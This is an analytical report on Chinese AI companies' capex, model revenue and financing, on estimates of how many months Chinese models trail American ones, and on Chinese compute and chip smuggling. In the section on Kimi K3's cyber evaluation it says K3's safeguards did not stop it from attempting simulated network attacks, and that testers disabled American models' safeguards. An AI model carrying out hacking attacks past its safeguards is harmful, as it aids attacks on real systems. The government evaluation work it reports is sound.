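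In China, the chip shortage had been limiting how much cash the companies spent. Tencent's capex fell during 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips. Supply improved in 2026, and the combined capex of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu roughly doubled between the first quarter and the second.

The businesses that fund the data centres have weakened. Operating profit at Alibaba's e-commerce group fell 44% in its 2026 financial year, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan. Huxiu reports that 57% of the big cloud companies' revenue in 2025 depended on Chinese consumers, through online shopping, entertainment and advertising. Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese hyperscalers earn 90% to 95% of their revenue at home, according to Lee. Their data centre budgets therefore depend more on Chinese consumers than on foreign investors.

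The companies are not about to run out of money. Moody's counts their sizeable net cash reserves as a strength. They have also begun to sell short-term investments and borrow more, according to World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*. But reserves can cover the gap only temporarily, so revenue must eventually catch up with spending.

### Model revenue covers less than 8% of the spending

Rhodium estimates the annualised revenue of all Chinese AI models, roughly what they would earn in a year at their current rate, at about $10.7 billion. That is 7.7% of the $139 billion of capex, which is the source of the "less than 8%" in Stan's *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

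| Developer | Annualised model revenue | Company value as a multiple of that revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 21 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34 |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | – |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | – |
| Zhipu | $1.6 billion | 46 |
| Moonshot | about $1 billion | 50 |
| MiniMax | about $0.8 billion | – |
| DeepSeek | about $0.5 billion | 163 |

The same calculation for the United States, counting only OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, gives $105 billion against $800 billion of capex, or 13%. Including revenue from Google's models would raise that percentage. Wright told the New York Times that the mismatch between revenue and capex is arguably worse in China, according to the Taiwanese news site udn.

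The 7.7% understates how much of the cost revenue covers, because it compares one year's revenue with equipment that lasts for several. If servers last five years, the 2026 purchases cost about $28 billion a year, and model revenue would cover 38% of that. But 38% is too high, since it leaves out equipment bought earlier, electricity and staff. Revenue is growing fast, however. Zhipu's rose twentyfold between January and August 2026, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026).

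The ratio also leaves out revenue that AI brings in through other products, such as cloud computing. Alibaba gives away many of its Qwen models partly so that customers will rent its cloud to run them. Its cloud business is growing, but the operating margin was only about 10% in the first half of 2026, against 39% at Amazon's cloud division and 34% at Google's. Alibaba's chief executive thinks 20% is possible.

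Advertising may matter more. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 22% to 43.6 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, and the company credited AI with improving its ads. Revenue rose by about 7.9 billion yuan for the quarter, or $4.7 billion at an annual rate. Even if AI caused the whole increase, adding it to model revenue would raise the coverage ratio only from 7.7% to about 11%.

ByteDance shows how much such indirect gains could be worth. Its chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but takes in less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly in shopping commissions. Its video app Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, earns an estimated 1 billion yuan a day from advertising. If better AI raised Douyin's advertising income by 1%, the gain would be at least ten times Doubao's revenue. Outsiders can't measure such effects well, and companies that have spent heavily on AI have an incentive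 to credit it for their growth.

### Why so much use brings in so little money

Chinese people and companies used about 140 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024, but they pay little for them. A standard task costs between $0.04 and $0.50 on most Chinese frontier models, compared with $1 to $2 on OpenAI's top models and $2 to $4 on Anthropic's, according to estimates by the testing firm Artificial Analysis cited by Expansión.

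Open weights are one limit on revenue. The developer earns nothing from customers who run the model on their own machines, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Cloud companies that didn't pay to train the model can also host it and sell access in competition with the developer. In August 2026 Zhipu released an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and halved its price for two weeks. By November about 20 other providers were charging less than Zhipu for it, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*.

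In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng argues that open weights limit profits but do not eliminate them. The Chinese investment site Gelonghui carries the transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed. Liang said DeepSeek sets its prices so that a server pays for itself in ten months. A server that runs for five years at that rate earns six times what it cost. Liang said outside hosts cannot undercut this price because DeepSeek runs its own models far more cheaply than they can. But if DeepSeek tried to earn a hundred times its costs, even an inefficient host could offer the same model for less.

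By this argument, an open-weight developer can charge more only while it runs its model more efficiently than anyone else. Zhipu's experience suggests that not every lab has this advantage.

Liang also thought that doubling DeepSeek's prices would nearly double its revenue, since customers would hardly use it less, but he preferred to keep prices low. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised them and began to charge more at busy times. Huxiu reports that most Chinese labs and cloud companies have raised prices this year. Some of the revenue gap therefore came from a choice to keep prices low, which companies have begun to reverse. Consumers may be harder to charge. When ByteDance tested Doubao subscriptions at 68, 200 and 500 yuan in May, many people's first worry was that the free version would get worse.

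Competition has also kept prices low. *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (China Innovation Watch, 2026) reports that DeepSeek set off the collapse in API prices in 2024. Liang told investors that the United States has perhaps three companies building foundation models while China has far too many, and that he expected three or four serious Chinese competitors to remain, according to a translation in The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology.

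Zhipu and MiniMax were each losing more than $10 for every dollar of revenue when they listed in January 2026. Growth has not yet fixed this. Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's fell from 25% to 18%.

The chip shortage also costs the labs revenue. Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba paused or limited new subscriptions for individuals between April and July 2026 because they lacked computing power, according to Caixin Global (2026).

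The labs get users in return for low income. By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China. Moonshot is trying to make money from that kind of reach. Its K3 model is open, but with 2.8 trillion parameters it is too large for most companies to run themselves, so they need a large cloud provider. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3, though the talks were at an early stage in November.

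### Bonds in America, shares and bank loans in China

American hyperscalers have filled the gap in their cash flow mostly with long-term bonds. The five that Rhodium studied raised a net $163 billion from debt in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, describes bonds as the hyperscalers' main source of financing. It notes that they also borrow through separate companies that own the data centres. These loans stay off their own balance sheets.

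They therefore need investors to keep buying their bonds, and demand has weakened. In February 2026 investors bid nearly $5 for every dollar of bonds the big technology companies offered, but by July they were bidding less than $2, according to an economist at the investment firm Apollo. That month Amazon had to pay extra interest to sell the longest-term bonds in a $25 billion issue.

Chinese hyperscalers hardly use bonds, even though they could borrow cheaply that way. Tencent and Baidu pay about 2.6% interest on their long-term yuan bonds, while the five American companies pay an average of about 4.4% on theirs. Rhodium found that the Chinese companies prefer bank loans, partly because loans require less disclosure and banks like data centres as collateral. ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China in September 2026. Alibaba instead planned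 in August to sell HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) of new shares.

Independent labs have few assets to borrow against, so they rely on selling shares. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026. Investors were paying for expected growth, valuing DeepSeek at 163 times its annualised revenue and Moonshot at 50 times. Wright told CNBC that China's frontier labs will depend heavily on a strong stock market. Chinese technology shares have already fallen sharply since July.

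Banks are experimenting with loans to labs and other companies that own little equipment. Caixin Global (2026) reported in August that two state-owned banks, Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China, now lend against a company's computing power and token use, but typically only a few million yuan per borrower. Like compute vouchers, loans of that size are of little use to a frontier lab.

Smaller data-centre operators take on a riskier kind of debt. In a finance lease, a leasing company buys the equipment and the operator pays for it in instalments. An operator can also sell chips it already owns to a leasing company and rent them back, which gives it cash to buy more. In the first half of 2026, 54.3% of China's new computing centres involved finance leases, according to figures from an official research institute reported in Huxiu. Fifteen licensed leasing firms took losses when a Sichuan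 company that had bought chips with this kind of debt went bankrupt. Lenders can't easily judge what used AI chips will be worth in three years. In November 2026 an official Communist Party publication warned against building data centres without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026).

### What DeepSeek could not afford

Wright expects financing to matter more than chips in the long run, the New York Times reported on 20 November 2026. The article also quoted Liang: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models available right now." Liang had told investors this months earlier, during DeepSeek's first fundraising, which closed in June, according to Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The transcript spread online in July, and its publication was one reason DeepSeek temporarily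 suspended its second round.

Liang said the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, and the largest Chinese ones tens of billions. DeepSeek could not train a model on the American scale even if it spent all its new money, about 50 billion yuan, on computing power, according to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Training alone would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting those needed for research. DeepSeek could not afford to run the finished model either.

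Liang's remark no longer describes how much money DeepSeek has, because its second funding round has since raised about twice as much as the first. Even when he made it, money was only part of the problem. At the same meeting, he said his purchasing team would be doing extremely well to spend 20 billion yuan on chips that year, because so few were for sale.

Scarcity also makes the chips on sale much more expensive. In November, sellers on a Chinese second-hand marketplace were asking nearly $3 million for an Nvidia server with eight chips of the same generation, about eight times the American price. At that price, 50,000 chips would cost about $19 billion, most of what DeepSeek has raised in its two rounds. A large buyer would probably pay less, and the asking price has risen fivefold since January, so it was lower when Liang spoke. At the American price, the same chips would cost about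 $2.3 billion, less than a third of DeepSeek's first round.

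## How close are Chinese models to the best American ones?

In 2026 Chinese companies are spending about a sixth as much on data centres as American ones, but the gap between their models is much smaller than that ratio suggests. Most measurements from this year put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind. A few put them almost level. The results differ because evaluators choose different tests and count from different dates, and some test only one skill, such as coding or hacking.

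### How to count the months

A capability lag is the time between an American model reaching a level of measured ability and a Chinese model reaching it. The usual method is to take the best Chinese model's score and find when an American model first exceeded it. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on an index kept by Epoch AI, a US research organisation that tracks AI progress. The first American model with a clearly higher score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. K2.6 was therefore about five months behind when it came out.

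The lag grows by a month for every month that Chinese labs go without releasing a better model, and shrinks as soon as they release a strong one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by September because American labs had released better models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). An estimate made just after a big Chinese release will therefore show a smaller lag than the average for the year.

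Another way to measure the gap is to estimate how long Chinese labs will need to match today's best American model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) points out that this forward lag is a forecast and therefore much less certain. If American progress has recently sped up, the forward lag will be longer than the backward one.

Many news reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence, the news company's research arm, put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. These percentages are hard to interpret because the size of a score gap depends on the test. If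 a test is so easy that every good model scores above 90%, a model from last year may trail the newest one by only a few points.

Any lag also depends on how fast American models improve. If a downturn slowed American labs, the lag could shrink without Chinese models improving any faster.

### The US government's estimate: eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, published the longest of the main estimates of the gap. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five fields. It found the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

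| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
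| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall ability, in points | All five | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI did not simply average these percentages. It borrowed from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students by taking into account how hard each question is. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

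p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, each 200-point lead triples the odds. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are 3^(460/200), or roughly 12, times as high.

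The twelvefold difference is in the odds of solving a task, not the number of tasks solved. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 58% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio is probably between 10 and 16.

To convert points into months, CAISI plotted 35 models by release date and fitted trend lines through the leading models from each country. V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

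DeepSeek's own technical report gave a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. It did worse on tests DeepSeek left out, including ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CAISI's hacking test.

Critics have objected to CAISI's choice of tests. *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article on the German AI news site The Decoder, says the agency probably has a political agenda and contrasts CAISI's chart, on which the gap widens, with an independent index on which it stays roughly constant. According to the Russian site takoekino.pro, other critics complained that outsiders can't reproduce the result because two of the nine tests are closed, and the gap is widest on those two.

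The scores partly support the second complaint. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on three of the nine tests. Two of these, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, are closed, and the third is the hacking test, which CAISI built from an existing collection of challenges. On the other six, V4 Pro is never more than seven points behind GPT-5.5, and it beats Opus 4.6 on four of them. CAISI weighted the fields equally, and the tests equally within each field, so the three tests with large gaps carry half the weight.

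CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmarks in advance. This rules out choosing tests by their results, though a suite can favour one side from the start. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. A better argument for CAISI's result is that the six other tests are mostly too easy to separate strong models. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96% on PUMaC, a mathematics contest, and even the small GPT-5.4 mini scored 93%. DeepSeek also can't have trained on PortBench, because CAISI has never published it.

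V4 Pro was clearly behind, but the eight-month estimate depends on how much weight hacking and abstract puzzles deserve. Other measures of the same model vary widely.

| Measure of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek selected | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI, attack on a simulated company network | more than 7 months |
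| CAISI | about 8 months |

The second row comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart that matches each leading open model with the earliest proprietary model to reach the same score. The two hacking figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The lag is shortest on public tests of everyday usefulness and longest on private tests and on long tasks that a model has to complete without help.

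### Epoch's index: from 14 months to about five

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more benchmarks than CAISI's suite. It also estimates one underlying ability for each model, but it fits both a difficulty (the ability needed to score 50%) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with ability) to each benchmark. This lets Epoch compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

Every model that has led this index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. For each day, it counted back to the last day when the best American model scored no more than one point above the current best Chinese model. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. When the data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so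 the lag was about eight months.

Epoch's next estimate, for 1 January to 28 May 2026, was four months. It measures something slightly different from the previous estimate, so the two don't show that the lag nearly halved. The newer estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country, but this makes little difference because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier models are closed. The counting rule matters more. Epoch refitted its index many times on resampled data and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag was six months. Epoch's earlier figure for open-weight models, covering 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag between open and closed models had grown a little.

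Epoch AI also thinks its four-month figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American labs do not release all their best models.

Epoch's newer figure covers only cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. Its score matched what closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

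Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, measured the gap differently and got a result similar to Epoch's four months. It used data from METR, a research non-profit that rates models by how long a human expert would take to do the tasks they complete half the time. With data up to 1 September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best closed models could handle tasks that take experts 8 to 12 hours.

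Mozilla also estimated that the length of tasks open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months, which looks optimistic. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy. When scaling01 fitted trend lines to Epoch's index in July, the Chinese and American lines never crossed.

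### Did Kimi K3 catch up?

The strongest evidence that China had caught up was Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing firm, gave it 57 points on its Intelligence Index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 60, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 59, which were both less than six weeks old. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argued in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI" that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models trail by six to eight months, according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

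The day after K3's release, scaling01 calculated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. The Epoch figure was based on the first few test results, which gave K3 a score of about 155.5, between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01, and K3 was very good at those. Epoch's index also includes FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems, and K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro there. Moonshot's own announcement listed 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking or the handling of very long texts.

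The British and American governments tested the hacking skills that Moonshot had left out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) begins with ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the best open model in June. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target machine. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

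The other test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Completed attacks, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards for this comparison, so the public versions would have done worse. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The testers' estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is also less certain than their estimates for other models, because they based it on ExploitBench alone. Even so, the difference is large. K3 improved on earlier Chinese models but didn't match the best American ones.

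Before K3 came out, UK AISI had found that open models' lag in hacking was narrowing. GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier on short tasks and about seven months earlier on network attacks, compared with a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warned that this trend did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. K3 was the first big test three months later, and it fell well short of that jump.

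Scaling01 projects that Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's general ability in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a likely range of about nine to 14 months. That lag would be roughly double K3's backward lag. On Epoch's index, Zhipu's models have been gaining about 16 points a year and Moonshot's about 14, close to OpenAI's 14 but below Anthropic's 18 to 25. Anthropic's figure depends on whether the estimate for Mythos Preview is included.

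### Artificial Analysis scores, version by version

The Artificial Analysis index gets more press attention than any other, and its scores are easy to misread. The firm occasionally changes the tests in the index, which can move a model's score by ten points or more, so only scores from the same version are comparable.

| When | American model | Chinese model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
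| After GLM-5.3's release in August | Claude Opus 5: 63 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: 60 | 3 |
| September, version 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1: 53 | Kimi K3: 44 | 9 |
| November, after another change | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

The August scores come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kimi K3's score fell 16 points between August and September because Artificial Analysis switched to a different set of tests.

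Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, appeared on 23 October 2026 and scored 55, the fourth-highest score in the world. K3 still scored 44, as it had in September, so the two months' scores are probably comparable. If so, K3.1 Pro had overtaken Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 53 in September. The index then changed again, and K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the new version. Claude Fable 5.2 led that version with 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

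The difference jumped to 18 points for two reasons, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed. American labs had released stronger models that autumn, and the new version added tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. K3.1 Pro's October score of 55 is only ten points below Fable 5.2's November score of 65, but comparing them is meaningless because the tests changed in between.

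Scores on individual tests are more informative than the total score. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), an article on the technology news site VentureBeat, reports that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training and that most of its gains came in tasks where a model takes many actions in a row.

| Test (October 2026) | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
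|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA: tasks in business software | 58% | 73% | 70% |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| CritPt: research-level physics | 23% | 25% | 32% |

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model works through a computer's command line, the score rose from 13% to 67% in three months. Scientific reasoning hardly improved. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1 on a scientific version of Terminal-Bench, against 63.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. In October the best Chinese model was level with a strong American one in practical coding and office work, but still behind in science.

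Many customers care more about practical work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

### What the scores leave out

Some of the apparent closeness comes from training aimed at well-known tests. Developers can train a model on problems similar to those in a public benchmark, raising its score without improving it equally at other work. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks the labs may be training for the tests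 without meaning to.

Tveit Ihle did this analysis before GLM-5.2 came out, but the pattern seems to have continued. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a review on the forum LessWrong, found that the model did worse the harder a test was to optimize for, though the review called the effect moderate. GLM-5.2 ranked 16th, behind several American models, on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that Tveit Ihle runs. Training on the outputs of American models may have a similar effect.

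The four extra months on private tests would explain much of the disagreement between Epoch's and CAISI's estimates for spring 2026. American labs tune their models to public tests too, so the private figures are not a pure measure of ability either, but they are probably the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

Release dates also distort the lag in the other direction, making it look shorter, because American labs often have better models than the ones they sell. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April for a restricted programme, and the public got a model of about the same ability, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Counting from June instead of February makes the Chinese lag about three and a half months shorter. scaling01 cautions that the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced, so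 the true difference could be smaller. Chinese labs have unreleased models as well, but scaling01 thinks American labs spend longer on safety testing, which would add about a month to the lag.

Chinese models look better when the comparison includes cost, which the benchmarks mostly leave out. UK AISI compared Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less.

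This advantage is fairly new. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on cost as well as performance. In its 2026 test, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Critics complained that CAISI compared V4 Pro with only one small American model. CAISI had excluded models that were much weaker than V4 Pro or much more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That affects the cost comparison but not the eight-month lag.

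The cost advantage also shrinks near the frontier. According to Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task in July, about three times as much as GLM-5.2 and almost as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.04. Moonshot then cut its prices by a third for K3.1 Pro, which made them half those of Opus 5.5.

K3 is too large for most companies to run themselves, since it needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Most organisations that download Chinese models to run on their own machines are therefore using models further behind the frontier than the headline lag suggests.

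### Four to eight months in late 2026, and probably growing

In early December 2026, the best Chinese models are probably four to eight months behind the best public American ones, and six or seven months is a better guess than four. The lower estimates, from Epoch, scaling01 and Mozilla, predate the strong American releases of the autumn and rely mostly on public tests. The lag is shorter for coding and office work, but longer for hacking and probably for advanced mathematics and science.

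By Epoch's index, the lag has shrunk from 14 months in May 2024 to about eight at the end of 2025 and about five when K3 appeared in July 2026. CAISI's tests suggest the lag was steady, at least until K3. In November 2025 CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking weaker at hacking and software engineering than Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months old, and the following spring it put V4 Pro eight months behind.

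The lag has probably grown since the summer. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index, near the top of the range UK AISI had found for GLM-5.2, and K3.1 Pro is far behind Fable 5.2 on the latest Artificial Analysis index. But the evidence is thin, because none of these sources gives a general lag in months for K3.1 Pro. Tom's Hardware suggested in November that the gap could reach nine months, but it named no source and seems to have treated Epoch's cyber figure as a general one.

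A strong Chinese release could cut the lag again within weeks, as K3 did, but it may take longer this time. Zhipu has reportedly postponed new models because it has lost access to some of the advanced chips it was renting abroad.

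## How much computing power do Chinese labs have?

Zhipu's loss of rented chips is one sign of a shortage that affects every leading Chinese lab. Epoch AI estimates that by June 2026 American companies owned computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, nearly eight times the equivalent of about 2.6 million that Chinese companies owned. The estimates were reported by udn, citing the New York Times.

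A lab divides its chips between training, experiments and serving users. Training begins with pre-training, in which thousands of linked chips process a huge amount of text for weeks and adjust the model's parameters. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools. Before a large run, researchers test new methods in many small ones, so a lab with few chips can test fewer ideas. Serving users, which engineers call inference, takes more chips as the number of customers grows, and agents that work for hours need far more than a chatbot does. Because serving customers brings in revenue, a lab short of chips has to choose between earning money now and building its next model.

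### How Epoch AI counts chips

Epoch AI adds up different chips in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch's *AI Chip Owners*.

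To estimate how many chips each company has, Epoch starts with chipmakers' reported revenue and divides it among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain numbers and publishes the median.

The unit measures only peak speed and ignores memory, the links between chips and software quality, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips. Epoch also counts chips by owner, so the 2.6 million excludes, for example, chips in Malaysia that a Chinese lab rents from a Singaporean company.

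Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar ratio from a separate count based on customs records. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had almost as much computing power as all of China. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch's work on smuggling implies that China had about 1.9 million, shared among dozens of companies. About 1.2 million of those came from legal purchases and China's own factories, and perhaps 660,000 were smuggled.

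### Nvidia chips bought legally

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia responded with weaker chips, such as the H800 and H20, that stayed within the limits. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a stronger chip from the same Hopper generation as the H100.

On 13 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, put this into a rule and began to review licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the seller has to show that the exports won't reduce the supply available to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. The full text, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing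 Commodities* (2026), also caps sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The chips pass through the United States on their way to China, which lets the US government collect a 25% tariff.

Washington then approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. By June, Chinese authorities had still not let domestic AI companies buy the chips, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, though several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, Reuters reported in a story carried by Republic World as *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so the chips in Hong Kong equal nearly a quarter of the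 computing power Chinese companies owned in June.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that those sales were $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The halt was a company decision and did not change the law. It did not affect Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, because Washington had never allowed their sale to China.

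### Smuggled chips

Smugglers usually buy servers legally in another country and divert them across the border. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China this way by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's compute. The lower figure is close to what indictments and investigative reporting document, according to Epoch's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The higher figures depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

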